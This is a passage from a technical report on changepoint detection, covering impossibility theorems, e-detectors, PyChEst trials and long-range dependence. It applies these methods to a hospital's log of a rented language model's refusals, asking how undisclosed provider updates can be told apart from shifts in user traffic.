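The limit of this construction is a single B-process with infinitely many switches. Two runs of it look the same, then often different, then the same again, without end. With the numbers above, and allowing for the 19% chance that at least one counter does not start at 0, the probability that D answers "different" is below 0.29 at lengths t₀, t₂, t₄ and so on, but above 0.355 at t₁, t₃, t₅ and so on. This probability therefore never converges, which contradicts the assumption that D is correct.

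The process depends on D, since its levels depend on how long D takes to reach a decision, and a different procedure would fail on a different process. The events are also extremely rare. If t₀ were 100, the first surprise would require about a hundred rises in a row, each with probability 0.1. No hospital will encounter this process. The theorem implies that no procedure has a guarantee covering every process in the class, but not that a hospital's own log is hard to judge.

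### Consequences for a single log

The theorem applies to a single log if the two streams are joined end to end. A method that could decide whether the joined log contains a change could also decide whether the same process produced both streams. Ryabko and Ryabko therefore conclude that no test for whether a changepoint exists can be consistent in this setting. No method can estimate the number of changes in general either, because it would have to distinguish zero changes from one.

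A less contrived process shows how this affects a log of ordinary length. Suppose a service has two pools of servers, one that refuses every question and one that answers every question. The router chooses the first pool by a fair coin toss, and after each response it switches pools with a small fixed probability. This process is stationary and ergodic, with a long-run refusal rate of 50%, and no one ever updates the service.

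Suppose the probability of a move is one in 10,000 and the log has 10,000 responses. The probability that the log contains exactly one move is then about 37%, and that move is equally likely to fall anywhere. A test that flags every log with a single move would therefore raise a false alarm on this service at least 37% of the time. To keep the false-alarm probability at 5%, the test can flag at most 5/37 of these one-move logs, or about 14%. It must leave the other 86% unflagged, even though they show the largest change possible, from answering everything to refusing everything or the reverse. A longer log does not help, because the same problem arises for a service with proportionally rarer moves.

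Staff who saw such a log would reasonably suspect an update, because they know that providers release updates and that routers seldom leave all traffic on one pool for weeks. But this is knowledge about how long dependence lasts in a real service, which the assumptions of stationarity and ergodicity do not include.

Ryabko uses similar two-state chains to show that the problem arises even for Markov processes. For two independent logs of any given length from the service above, moves can be made so rare that neither log is likely to contain one. The first log is then all 0s and the second all 1s with probability close to 25%. A test with a guaranteed false-alarm level below 25% must therefore return "same" for this pair of logs. But two different processes, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1, produce the same pair, so the test never tells them apart.

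A weaker kind of test, which gives the right answer in the limit but has no fixed false-alarm level, works for Markov chains because each ergodic chain's dependence on its past decays exponentially fast. The theorem rules out even this test for stationary ergodic processes in general.

### No error bound for a finite log

The two-pool service also shows why no result for the whole class can include a margin of error. For a log of any length n, suppose the probability of a move is 1/(100n). About 99% of such logs contain no move, so their observed refusal rate is 0% or 100% even though the true rate is 50%. So no number of responses is large enough to guarantee a good estimate for every process in the class.

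An alarm that runs while data arrive has the same limitation. Suppose its designer guarantees at most a 5% chance that it rings during the first 10,000 responses, for every stationary ergodic process. Checking whether it has rung by then is a test on a log of 10,000 responses, so the alarm must stay silent on at least 86% of the one-move logs. The designer can control false alarms over the whole class by building an alarm that hardly ever rings, but no alarm can do this and also detect every change.

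### Why a known change can still be located

An analyst can locate a change just by comparing the distances at different splits with one another. To decide whether a change exists at all, the analyst must compare the largest distance with zero, which requires a threshold that separates noise from a small real difference. Assuming that the data are stationary and ergodic is not enough to set that threshold.

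Ryabko describes how any fixed scheme goes wrong. As the logs grow, the estimated distance between the two processes may keep falling until a reasonable procedure outputs "same". The estimate may then stay at some small value for so long that the procedure has to switch its output to "different", and later the estimate may start to fall again.

Extra information about the candidates can remove the need for a threshold. Suppose the hospital has one log from version A of a model, one from version B, and a new log that must come from one of the two. It can choose the version whose log is closer to the new one in distributional distance. Ryabko and Ryabko prove that this rule makes only finitely many errors as all three logs grow. The hospital could use it to check whether a provider had rolled back a known update, but not to detect an unknown version C.

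A test also becomes possible when the analyst knows the probability of every pattern under the original process, rather than having only a sample from it. For each log length n, the analyst calculates how far a log from that process typically strays from the known probabilities, and treats any log outside a chosen radius as evidence of a different process. The radius is set so that the false-alarm probability is at most 5% at every length. Ryabko and Ryabko show that this test misses any other stationary ergodic process only finitely many times. Someone who could run an identical copy of the model on a fixed probe might come close to knowing these probabilities, but the hospital is far from knowing them because it has only a log of varied questions.

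### What the algorithms return when nothing changed

The single-change estimator returns a position even when nothing changed. That position reflects noise, which is larger near the ends of the sequence, so false changepoints tend to appear there. For 10,000 fair coin flips, the shares of 1s on the two sides typically differ by about 1.0 percentage point when the split is in the middle, and by about 1.7 points when it is a tenth of the way from either end.

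The list estimator also returns at least one candidate, because it sets no minimum score. Its guarantee covers only as many entries as there are changes, so it covers none when there are no changes.

If the analyst sets the number of processes to two, the clustering method must report at least one change, because each cluster contains at least one piece of the log, so two neighbouring pieces somewhere must belong to different clusters. The multi-grid method returns as many changepoints as the analyst requests. With both methods, the analyst's input therefore determines whether a change is reported.

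Setting the missing threshold by shuffling the responses would make it far too low, because shuffling destroys the dependence between neighbouring responses. The analyst would put the responses in random order many times, run the method on each shuffled log, and see how large the distance gets by chance. But averages in the sticky stream fluctuate three times as much as averages in a shuffled copy.

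### What stronger assumptions make possible

If the analyst can bound how slowly frequencies converge, a valid threshold exists and the impossibility result no longer applies. The table compares the main options.

| What the analyst assumes | What a method can then guarantee |
|---|---|
| Stationary ergodic segments and the number of changes | Correct positions in the limit, with no error rate |
| A completely known original process | A fixed false-alarm probability at every log length, and finitely many misses |
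| Dependence that fades at a fast enough rate | The correct number of changes, including zero, with probability approaching 1, and a rate for the error in their positions |
| Independent samples | The same, with nearly the best possible rate |
| A stated limit on behaviour before the change | A minimum average time between the start of monitoring and a false alarm |

### Methods that assume fading dependence

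*Nonparametric data segmentation in multivariate time series via joint characteristic functions* (McGonigle and Cho, 2025) presents a method called NP-MOJO. It slides two adjacent windows of G observations each along the log. Between the two windows, it compares the distribution of pairs of values that are a fixed number of places apart, called the lag. At lag 0 it compares single values, and at lag 1 neighbouring pairs. It reports a change where the difference reaches a local peak above a threshold proportional to √(log n / G).

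The threshold works because McGonigle and Cho assume limits on the dependence. The influence of a random shock on later values must fade roughly exponentially, and the β-mixing coefficient, which measures the dependence between events m places apart, must shrink at least as fast as 1/m. Under these conditions, the differences in a stretch without changes are at most of the order of the threshold, while those at a sufficiently large change exceed it. The values must also be continuous, as log probabilities are, so the theorem does not cover a stream of 0s and 1s.

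If every segment is at least twice the window length G, the method finds the correct number of changes, including zero, with probability approaching 1 as the number of observations n grows. The error in each estimated position is at most of order √(G log n) divided by the size of the change, or log n divided by the square of that size if the data are independent. With 10,000 observations and the recommended window of a sixth of them, √(G log n) is about 124 and log n is about 9. Both bounds also include unspecified constant factors.

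The analyst must also choose suitable lags. McGonigle and Cho give an example in which the correlation between neighbouring values changes from 0.5 to −0.5. The correlation at even lags stays the same (0.25 at lag 2, for instance), so the method detects this change only at odd lags. It would also miss any change that appears only in patterns of three or more values, whereas a method using the distributional distance would eventually detect it.

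The constant in the threshold depends on the strength of the dependence, which the analyst does not know. McGonigle and Cho therefore estimate the threshold with a bootstrap, which imitates repeated samples from a single dataset. Their bootstrap multiplies terms in the statistic by random weights that are correlated over time, to keep some of the dependence that shuffling would destroy. For a log of 10,000 entries, their recommended setting makes the correlation between weights fade over about 32 entries. If refusals came in runs of thousands, the bootstrap would preserve little of the real dependence, and the threshold could again be too low.

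A stricter assumption gives a more explicit probability. Madrid Padilla, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Change point detection and inference in multivariable nonparametric models under mixing conditions*, require the α-mixing coefficients to fall exponentially. The coefficient at distance k is the largest difference between the probability that two events k places apart both occur and the product of their separate probabilities. The observations must also have smooth probability densities, which again excludes 0s and 1s. For a log of length T, their method has a probability of at least 1 − C/T of finding the right number of changes and placing all of them within a stated error. The constant C does not depend on T, but an analyst needs its value to calculate a numerical bound on the probability of error.

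A second step refines the positions and gives their limiting distribution, which Madrid Padilla and colleagues use to construct confidence intervals. Such intervals are impossible for stationary ergodic processes in general. The practical version of the intervals relies on an approximation for small changes. The method compares only the distributions of single observations, so it would not detect a change that affected only their order.

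Both methods depend on an assumption about mixing that is hard to check. The hospital would have to argue from its knowledge of the service that dependence between responses fades quickly enough. The two-pool service is a two-state Markov chain, so its dependence fades exponentially, but this takes thousands of responses when moves between pools are rare. The guarantees would then apply only to logs much longer than the typical time between moves.

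### What independence adds

With independent samples, statisticians can also work out which changes are too small to find. *Optimal nonparametric change point detection and localization* (Madrid Padilla, Yu and colleagues, 2019) measures the size of a change by κ, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions before and after it. For refusals, κ is the change in the refusal rate. No algorithm can guarantee consistent results for all distributions when κ√δ is below a constant of order 1, where δ is the length of the shortest segment. If the refusal rate changes by 3 percentage points, κ√δ reaches 1 when the shortest segment has about 1,100 responses.

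They also prove that the error in the estimated position of a change cannot in general be smaller than about 1/κ², which for the same change is again about 1,100 responses. Their algorithm, which searches many randomly chosen intervals of the log, comes within logarithmic factors of both limits. These limits describe the worst case and are only accurate up to constant factors, and a shift between two very low refusal rates can be easier to find. A subtle change is still hard to date, even under the most favourable assumption about dependence.

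Unlike mixing, independence can be tested. Ryabko notes that a consistent test exists for independence against all other stationary ergodic processes. The test would probably reject independence for the hospital's log, because conversations and shared servers link neighbouring responses.

### Alarms with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Sequential methods, which raise an alarm while data arrive, can control false alarms without assuming independence or a mixing rate. Instead, the analyst has to specify what counts as normal. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start from a class of possible processes before the change. An e-detector is a running score M that is never negative and satisfies

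E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every process in the class and every rule τ for deciding when to stop. In other words, if nothing changes, the expected score when monitoring stops is no greater than the expected number of observations so far.

The method raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, where the analyst chooses α. M_τ is then at least 1/α, so the inequality implies that E[τ], the average time to a false alarm, is also at least 1/α. With α = 0.0001, the average is at least 10,000 observations. This bound holds for data of any length and contains no unknown constants.

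For the hospital, the class could contain every process in which the next response has at most a 2% chance of being a refusal, whatever came before. To watch for a rise to 5%, the hospital would add 1 to the previous score after each response and multiply the result by 2.5 for a refusal or by about 0.969 for an answer. These factors average 1 at a refusal rate of exactly 2%, so the score grows by at most 1 per response on average and satisfies the definition. If the rate rises to 5%, the score starts to grow exponentially and typically reaches 10,000 within a few hundred responses.

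The words "whatever came before" make this a strong condition. In a stream with a long-run refusal rate of 2%, one refusal may make another more likely right after it, for instance because the user rephrases the same question. That stream is outside the class, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The hospital could set a higher limit to allow for runs of refusals, but the alarm would then be less sensitive. An alarm is evidence only that the stream has left the class, which could happen because callers started asking riskier questions.

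Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They define the original state as an average difference of at most −1 and look for a rise above +1, assuming only that no game has a difference of more than 80 points. They set the method so that, if no change happens, the first false alarm comes after at least 1,000 games on average. It raises an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. The method needs no model of how results vary or depend on one another, but it needs the limit of −1, which Shin and colleagues chose after seeing the team's poor first season. They prove bounds on the detection delay only for some classes of data, and typically assume that the data after the change are independent of those before it.

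An outsider monitoring a language model often cannot define separate sets of normal and changed behaviour, because a new version may behave like another acceptable version. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) addresses this case with a framework in which the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class. The analyst still has to choose that class. If it contained all stationary ergodic processes, it would include the two-pool service, and no method could both keep false alarms rare and catch every abrupt change.

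## Trials on simulated data

Simulations give some idea of how long a log has to be, which the theorems on locating changes do not establish. Researchers know where the changes are in simulated data because they generate it themselves. Khaleghi, Ryabko and Zierahn report trials in four papers published between 2012 and 2021. All four use the same kind of artificial process, called an irrational rotation.

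### The irrational rotation

Imagine a point on a circle of circumference 1. It starts at a random position and moves forward by a fixed distance β (beta) at every step. If R_i is its position after i steps, then

R_i = R_{i−1} + β, minus 1 if the sum is 1 or more

The process outputs a 1 when R_i is at least 0.5, meaning the point is in the second half of the circle, and a 0 otherwise. With β = 0.5, the point jumps back and forth between two opposite positions, so the output is the strictly alternating stream.

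The process is stationary because the starting position is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. Moving every possible position forward by the same distance keeps them evenly spread, so a pattern such as 11 is as likely at step 5,005 as at step 5.

It is also ergodic if β is irrational, meaning not a ratio of two whole numbers. The point then never returns to the same position, and in the long run it spends equal time in equal lengths of the circle, wherever it started. A rational β can break ergodicity. With β = 1/3, the point cycles through three positions and the output repeats either 001 or 011, depending on the start, so the share of 1s in a log is either a third or two thirds. Computers can store only rational numbers, so Khaleghi and Zierahn use values with many digits, such as 0.452341643253462432, for which the cycle is far longer than any log.

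The process is not mixing, because digits do not become nearly independent as the distance between them grows. With the value of β just given, 42 steps take the point around the circle almost exactly 19 times and return it very close to where it began, so digits 42 places apart agree 99.7% of the time. Digits 619 places apart agree 99.9% of the time, and digits at some greater distances agree even more often.

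Half of the circle produces 1s whatever the value of β, so the share of 1s is always 50%. But when β changes from 0.4523… to 0.6345…, as in the 2021 trials, the probability of the pair 11 rises from 4.8% to 13.5%.

Khaleghi and Zierahn also use a noisy version called a hidden irrational rotation. It replaces each 0 with a random number between 0 and 1, and each 1 with a random number between 0.9 and 1.9. Single values again have the same distribution for every β. The two ranges overlap only between 0.9 and 1, so the underlying digit can still be determined from nine values in ten.

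### PyChEst against wild binary segmentation

Khaleghi and Zierahn's software package PyChEst implements the list estimator and the clustering method. Their first demonstration with dependent data reuses the 8,000 independent 0s and 1s with changes at 2,000 and 6,500. They replaced each entry with the average of that entry and the 24 after it, which moves the centre of each change about 12 entries earlier. The clustering method returned 1,989 and 6,489, both within two entries of the shifted centres.

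The main trials compare the clustering method with wild binary segmentation, which Fryzlewicz (2014) introduced in *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection*. Ordinary binary segmentation looks for the split at which the averages on the two sides differ most, adjusted for the lengths of the sides, and then repeats the search on each side. It can miss changes that offset one another. In one of Fryzlewicz's examples, a signal of 300 values changes at 130, 150 and 170, but the search over the whole signal peaks near 100 and misses all three changes. The wild version searches many randomly chosen stretches of the signal, some of which are likely to contain only one change. Fryzlewicz proves that it finds the right number of changes and their positions when the noise is independent and normally distributed.

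Khaleghi and Zierahn first tested logs with a single change, running each setting 20 times. The errors of both PyChEst and wild binary segmentation shrank towards zero in logs of 500 to 4,500 independent 0s and 1s. In logs of 5,000 to 30,000 entries from hidden rotations, PyChEst's error also approached zero, but wild binary segmentation's error stayed high.

They then generated logs of 60,000 entries with two changes, in which the first and last segments came from the same process. In the independent data, each entry was 1 with probability 0.8 in the first segment, 0.5 in the second and 0.8 in the third. The table gives the average error over 200 runs.

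| Data | PyChEst | Wild binary segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 0s and 1s | 0.000151 | 0.000124 |
| Hidden rotations | 0.000143 | 1 |

The small errors are fractions of the log's length. On independent data, PyChEst's error was about nine entries and wild binary segmentation's was about seven, so PyChEst lost little accuracy by not assuming independence. On hidden rotations, PyChEst's error was again about nine entries.

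Khaleghi and Zierahn score a run as 1 whenever a method reports the wrong number of changes, however accurate its positions are. The 1 in the table therefore means that wild binary segmentation got the number wrong in every run on hidden rotations. A program that always reported changes at 25% and 75% of the log, without looking at the data, would score 0.10 on hidden rotations, where the true changes are at 30% and 60%. A single wrong count in 200 runs would raise the average by 0.005, so PyChEst must have found exactly two changes in every run.

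Khaleghi and Zierahn attribute that failure to long-range dependence. A simpler explanation is that wild binary segmentation tests for changes in the average, and the average of a hidden rotation is 0.95 for every β, so it was correct to report no changes in the average. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) extends the method to dependent data but still tests only for changes in the average, so the extended method would have no change to detect here either. The trial shows that PyChEst can detect a kind of change that wild binary segmentation cannot, but it does not isolate the effect of dependence.

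Khaleghi and Zierahn also gave PyChEst more information than they gave wild binary segmentation. They supplied the true number of processes, m = 2, which forces PyChEst to report at least one change. They also supplied a valid lower bound of 0.21 on segment length, which limits its list to four candidates. For wild binary segmentation, they set only an upper limit of four on the number of changes, so it could report none.

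The shortest segment is 30% of the log according to the paper's text and 28% according to the table's caption. This discrepancy does not affect whether the lower bound is valid, since both figures are above 21%.

### The earlier trials

The three earlier papers test the algorithms without a competing method from outside this line of work. The table summarises their designs.

| Year | Data | Changes | Entries in the log | Runs | What the algorithm received |
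|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rotations | 3 | 1,000 to 20,000 | 20 | A lower bound on segment length |
| 2014 | Hidden rotations | 3 | 1,000 to 60,000 | 40 | A lower bound and the number of processes |
| 2016 | Hidden rotations | 4, 5 or 6 | Varied | 20 | The number of changes |
| 2016 | Rotations | 4 | 30,000 | 10 | The number of changes |

In the 2012 trial of the list estimator, Khaleghi and Ryabko placed the changes at random but made every segment at least 23% of the log. There were four segments, so none could exceed 31% and their lengths could vary little. The average error fell towards zero as the logs grew. In a second trial, they fixed the log length at 20,000 and varied the lower bound supplied to the algorithm from 0.01 to 0.35, with 25 runs for each value. The error stayed low over a wide range of values below the true minimum of 0.23. An analyst can therefore set the bound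 fairly low without losing much accuracy, at least on data like these.

The changes in the 2014 trial of the clustering method were much subtler than those in the 2021 trial. Khaleghi and Ryabko used three processes with β of about 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, so the probability of the underlying pair 11 moved by only about two percentage points at each of the first two changes. The noise was also heavier, and more than half of the values could have come from either a 0 or a 1. A run that found the wrong number of changes again counted as an error of 1. The average error still converged to zero over lengths up to 60,000.

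In their 2016 trials, Khaleghi and Ryabko tested the multi-grid method on logs with four, five and six changes. The error fell as the logs grew longer and was slightly higher when there were more changes. Their measure adds up the errors at all the changes, so it would rise with the number of changes even if the method located each one equally well.

The other 2016 trial kept the log at 30,000 entries and shortened one segment in steps from 5,000 entries to 1,000. The error rose as the segment shrank. This matters because a faulty update that a provider quickly withdraws would leave only a short segment in the log.

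### Why rotations are an easy test

Theorems that assume mixing don't cover rotations, so the trials show that the algorithms can work where those theorems don't apply. But long-range dependence usually causes problems by making averages converge slowly, and the averages of a rotation converge quickly. In 10,000 entries with β = 0.4523…, the number of 1s is always within 30 of 5,000, wherever the point starts. The number of heads in 10,000 fair coin flips typically differs from 5,000 by about 50. Averages of the hidden rotations in the 2021 trials fluctuate only about half as much as averages of independent draws from the same distribution.

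The changes in these trials are also easier to detect than some that the theorems cover. In a rotation, the probability of the pair 11 is 0.5 minus the distance between successive positions, measured the shorter way around the circle, so any two rotations with different process distributions differ in how often 11 occurs. The theorems also cover changes that appear only in patterns of ten or fifty symbols, but no trial here includes one. NP-MOJO, which compares pairs of values a fixed distance apart, would have been a more informative competitor than wild binary segmentation, even though its own guarantees require mixing.

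Every log in the four papers contains at least one change, and every algorithm that needed the number of processes or changes received the correct one. The trials therefore do not measure how often the methods report changes in a log that has none, or how badly they perform when the analyst supplies the wrong number. The hospital would need to know both before acting on a result.

### When dependence looks like a change

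Other kinds of long-range dependence can make an unchanged stream look as if it had changed. A standard example is fractional Gaussian noise, in which the correlation between values k places apart falls roughly in proportion to k^(2H − 2), where H is between 0.5 and 1. The typical fluctuation of an average of n values is n^(H − 1) times that of a single value. With H = 0.85, averaging 100 times as many values only halves the fluctuation, whereas with independent values it would fall to a tenth. The stream stays above or below its long-run average for long periods, so a log that covers one high period and one low period looks like two segments with different averages.

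Berkes, Horváth and colleagues (2006), in *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean*, prove that this misleads one of the most widely used tests for a change in the average. The test uses the CUSUM statistic (short for "cumulative sum"),

T_n = max_k |S_k − (k/n) S_n| / (s_n √n)

where S_k is the sum of the first k values and s_n estimates the size of the noise, allowing for short-range dependence. If nothing changes and dependence fades quickly, T_n settles into a known distribution, which supplies the threshold for the test. If the average changes, T_n grows without limit. Berkes and colleagues show that it also grows without limit when the data have long-range dependence and nothing changes. The longer the log, the more likely a false alarm becomes. Krämer and Sibbertsen, in *Testing for Structural Changes in the Presence of Long Memory*, reach a similar conclusion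 for two CUSUM tests used in regression.

Occasional shifts in a process can also be mistaken for long-range dependence, as Diebold and Inoue (1999) show in *Long Memory and Structural Change*. In one simulation of 10,000 values, the average had a 1% chance of shifting at each step. They applied a standard estimator of d, a measure of long-range dependence that is zero for independent data, and obtained 0.785.

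Diebold and Inoue's analysis includes processes that switch at random between two states, as the two-pool service does. A log that covers only a few moves between pools can appear to have long-range dependence. In the published version, *Long Memory and Regime Switching* (2001), they state that switching can be confused with long-range dependence "even asymptotically". That result assumes that switches become rarer as the log grows, an assumption they describe in the earlier draft as a thought experiment rather than a literal model.

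Berkes and colleagues propose a test to distinguish a single change from long-range dependence. The analyst splits the log at the most likely changepoint and computes the CUSUM statistic separately on each side. Both statistics should be small if the log contains one real change and otherwise only short-range dependence, and large if it has long-range dependence. The test rejects the single-change explanation when the larger statistic exceeds a threshold, which is 1.48 for a 5% risk of rejecting it wrongly.

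Berkes and colleagues applied the test to the squared daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 1992 to 1999, to check for a change in volatility. The larger statistic was 1.34, so the test did not reject the hypothesis of a single change. This is weak evidence that a change happened, because the test at the 5% level rejected that hypothesis for only 20% of 1,000 series simulated with long-range dependence and no change. Each simulated series had the same length as the Dow Jones data, 2,021 days. The simulated series often contained two periods of different volatility, and splitting the data between them hid much of the dependence.

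Gerstenberger (2018), in *Robust Discrimination between Long-Range Dependence and a Change in Mean*, simulated series with strong long-range dependence (H = 0.9). The original version of the test detected this dependence in 0.3% of series of 500 values, 27% of series of 2,000 and 61% of series of 5,000. A different estimate of the noise gave a better balance between the two kinds of error.

Gerstenberger also developed a version based on which value in each pair is larger, so a few extreme values have little influence. It performed about as well as the original on clean data and better when she multiplied four values in each series by 50. Her theorem requires continuous values, so it could apply to log probabilities but not to a stream of 0s and 1s.

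The hospital could therefore have a few thousand responses and a clear shift in the refusal rate, but no reliable way to tell from the log alone whether the service changed or the rate drifted by chance. PyChEst would not solve this problem, because a long period of frequent refusals in a finite log can produce a high-scoring candidate changepoint even if the service did not change. None of the four papers tests the algorithms on fractional Gaussian noise or any other process whose averages converge this slowly.

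### Use on language models

All the trials of these algorithms described here use synthetic numbers, not text or log probabilities from a language model. A search for PyChEst by name found no study that applied it to a language model's output, but such a search would miss work that used the same algorithms under another name.

Khaleghi and Zierahn's software is still available as a Python package, whose last listed release dates from October 2021, and as an R package, Zierahn and Khaleghi's *Package 'RChest'*, which has a build from May 2026. Each simulated segment keeps the same β throughout, but a trial on a deployed model's output would have to deal with questions that change from hour to hour.

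## How changing user traffic affects the stationarity condition

Suppose the hospital also runs a general assistant for its staff on the same rented model. Programmers ask it about code and clinicians ask it medical questions. The model refuses 2% of coding prompts and 20% of medical prompts. In January, 90% of the prompts are about coding and 10% are medical, so the overall refusal rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

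By June more clinicians have joined, and medical prompts make up 30% of the total. The refusal rate is now 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%, almost twice what it was, although the provider has changed nothing.

Now suppose that in the spring the provider made the model more permissive, so that it refuses only 8% of medical prompts. June's overall rate is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 8% = 3.8%, the same as in January, even though the provider has cut the medical refusal rate by more than half.

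### Separating the traffic from the model

In both cases, the probability that the response at time t is y is

P_t(y) = Σ_x q_t(x) M_t(y | x)

Here q_t(x) is the probability that the prompt sent at time t is x, and M_t(y | x), the service's response law, is the probability that the service answers x with y. M depends on the weights, the system prompt, the routing and the serving software. An undisclosed update is a change in M. The hospital wants to detect changes in M, but a changepoint method applied to the log tests for changes in P, which also depends on q.

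The difference between two months splits into two parts. If r(x) is the refusal rate for prompts of type x, the change in the overall rate is

Σ_x [q_Jun(x) − q_Jan(x)] r_Jan(x) + Σ_x q_Jun(x) [r_Jun(x) − r_Jan(x)]

In the second scenario, the change in traffic raises the rate by 3.6 percentage points and the change in the model lowers it by 3.6, so they cancel. These sizes depend on which month's figures the analyst holds fixed. With January's traffic mix, the more permissive model lowers the rate by only 1.2 points, and the change in traffic then adds 1.2. When both have changed, the analyst therefore can't attribute a unique share of the shift to the model.

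A pattern-based method's ability to find the hidden update depends on the order of the prompts. If each prompt's topic is independent of the others, the refusals form an independent stream with a rate of 3.8% both before and after the update. The process distribution is therefore unchanged, and no method can find the update from the refusals alone. But if users send long runs of prompts on the same topic, so that neighbouring prompts almost always share a topic, the pattern 11 (two refusals in a row) has a probability of about 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.44% in January and 0.7 × 0.02² + 0.3 × 0.08² = 0.22% in June. A method based on the distributional distance could eventually find that change, but it could not attribute it to the model, because a change in how users group their questions can also alter the frequency of 11.

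### Steady traffic

Information theorists would call M a channel. *Entropy and Information Theory* (Gray, 1990) defines a channel as a collection of probability distributions for the output sequence, one for each input sequence. A channel is stationary if delaying all the inputs delays the outputs by the same amount and has no other effect. It is memoryless if, given the prompts, the service draws each response independently from the distribution for its own prompt. A fixed language model roughly fits this description, because anything it uses from earlier in a conversation is part of the current prompt, and the software draws new random numbers for each response.

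Gray proves that stationary inputs and a stationary channel produce a stationary sequence of input-output pairs. For a memoryless model, the reason is visible in the probability of two successive responses:

P(y₁, y₂) = Σ q(x₁, x₂) M(y₁ | x₁) M(y₂ | x₂)

The sum runs over all pairs of prompts. If the traffic is stationary, q(x₁, x₂) is the same at every position. M never changes, so the sum is then also the same at every position. The same holds for longer patterns.

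Two ergodic processes can combine into one that is not ergodic. Suppose the topics alternate between coding and medical, and two servers take turns answering. One server refuses 20% of medical prompts and the other 8%, while both refuse 2% of coding prompts. If the first topic and the first server are each chosen at random, each sequence is ergodic by itself. But the starting positions determine whether medical prompts always go to the stricter server, for a long-run refusal rate of 11%, or always to the more lenient one, for a rate of 5%.

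Gray shows that this cannot happen if the channel is stationary and "output weakly mixing", meaning that, for given inputs, outputs far apart are nearly independent on average. A memoryless model meets this condition because its responses are independent once the prompts are given. Stationary ergodic traffic through a fixed, memoryless model therefore gives a stationary ergodic stream, even if the prompts depend strongly on one another. Between updates, such a stream satisfies the assumptions of the theorems on locating changes.

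Position in the log counts responses, not hours. If the number of users doubles but the kinds of prompt and their order follow the same probability distribution as before, a log with one entry per response remains stationary, but a log of refusals per hour does not. A log with one entry per token gives long answers more weight than short ones. Gray warns that mathematical shifts may not correspond to shifts in physical time when the number of outputs per input varies.

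### Daily and weekly cycles

Real traffic varies with the time of day. Suppose 30% of the assistant's prompts are medical by day and 10% at night, with equal numbers of prompts in each period. The refusal rate then alternates between 7.4% and 3.8%. This stream is not stationary, but its average refusal rate converges to 5.6% over time.

Such a stream can be asymptotically mean stationary. *Ergodic Properties and Ergodic Limits*, a chapter of lecture notes based on Gray's work, treats the law of such a process as the sum of a stationary mean and a remainder that averages to zero. In this example, the mean is 5.6%, and the remainder is +1.8 points by day and −1.8 by night.

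Gray proves that asymptotically mean stationary traffic passed through a stationary channel produces an asymptotically mean stationary stream, so this property carries over from the prompts to the responses. The stream's long-run frequencies are those the model would produce from the long-run average traffic. Here that average is 80% coding and 20% medical, so the long-run frequency is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%.

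For segments of this kind, Khaleghi and Ryabko's theorem requires the long-run frequencies to differ before and after the change. An update that alters only timing can fail this requirement. For example, if a provider switched a stricter model from daytime to nighttime use and the traffic did not vary, the long-run frequencies would stay the same.

In a finite log, daily traffic cycles average out only if the windows being compared contain many of them. A window of 1.5 days that includes two daytimes and one night has an expected refusal rate 0.6 percentage points above the long-run figure. The excess falls to 0.09 points for a window of 10.5 days and 0.03 points for one of 30.5 days. A method that compares half-day windows finds a difference of 3.6 points twice a day.

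The relevant cycle is probably a week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, cite research finding that people use conversational AI most during working hours and on weekdays, and expect the daily rhythm to differ at weekends. A later section examines traffic records.

When traffic follows a weekly cycle, the list estimator requires long segments because it compares the two halves of each cell. If a cell covers one week, one half may contain only weekdays while the other contains the weekend. For each half to cover a whole week, a cell must cover two weeks, and the shortest segment, which is three cells long, must last at least six weeks. For each half to cover four weeks, the shortest segment must last 24 weeks, so the method would not be reliable for a provider that updated its model every two months.

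Another option is to treat each week as one observation. Gray's results on stationarity also apply to shifts by whole blocks, so a process that repeats weekly can be stationary from week to week even if it is not stationary from hour to hour. Each block must contain the same number of entries, which the hospital could arrange by sampling equally from every hour of the week. Half a year of data would then contain only 26 observations, though each would be very detailed.

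### Trends, launches and school terms

Cycles average out because the traffic keeps returning to the same states, but some changes in user behaviour are permanent. Khaleghi and Ryabko (2019), in *Clustering piecewise stationary processes*, note that stationarity often fails in applications because "events can happen from which there is no coming back". Their examples are a user changing jobs, buying a new phone or having a child. After such an event, the user stops doing some things and starts doing others.

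A product launch can create a changepoint in the whole stream even if the model stays the same. If the hospital gives every clinician access on 1 March, the share of medical prompts jumps and stays high. The log then has a changepoint on 1 March in the sense that the theorems use, and a good algorithm will find it. The algorithm has correctly detected a change in the stream, but the hospital would be wrong to treat 1 March as the date of a model update. If the provider admits to one update and the hospital searches for one changepoint, the estimator may return the launch date because the launch changed the responses more than the update did.

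The cycle of school terms takes a year, so a teaching hospital would need many years of responses from one version of the model to average it out, and providers usually replace a version much sooner. In a log of ordinary length, the start of term is therefore another changepoint. A log that covers both term and holiday under both an old and a new model can contain four different processes. The clustering method could separate them if the hospital set the number of processes to four, but it would not show which boundaries came from the students and which from the provider.

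A steady trend is harder still, because it has no changepoint to find. Suppose the medical share rises evenly from 10% to 30% between January and June, so that the expected refusal rate rises linearly from 3.8% to 7.4%. Wherever the log is split, the average expected rate on each side is the rate at that side's midpoint, and the two midpoints are half a log apart. The expected difference is therefore 1.8 points for every split. The curve that should peak at the changepoint is flat except for noise, so noise determines the date the estimator returns. Because the noise is largest near the ends of the log, that date will often lie close to one of the margins.

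The averages would converge only if the trend levelled off and the hospital went on recording for much longer.

### When responses change the traffic

So far we have assumed that prompts are independent of the model's behaviour, but users react to responses, so an update can change the traffic as well as the responses. Suppose that users retry each refused medical question once, and that retries are refused at the same rate as first attempts. Out of 1,000 original questions, 100 are medical. At a refusal rate of 20%, they produce 120 medical prompts, which make up 11.8% of the log. If an update raises the rate to 40%, they produce 140 medical prompts, or 13.5% of the log, and the overall refusal rate rises from 4.1% to 7.1%. Without retries, it would have risen only from 3.8% to 5.8%.

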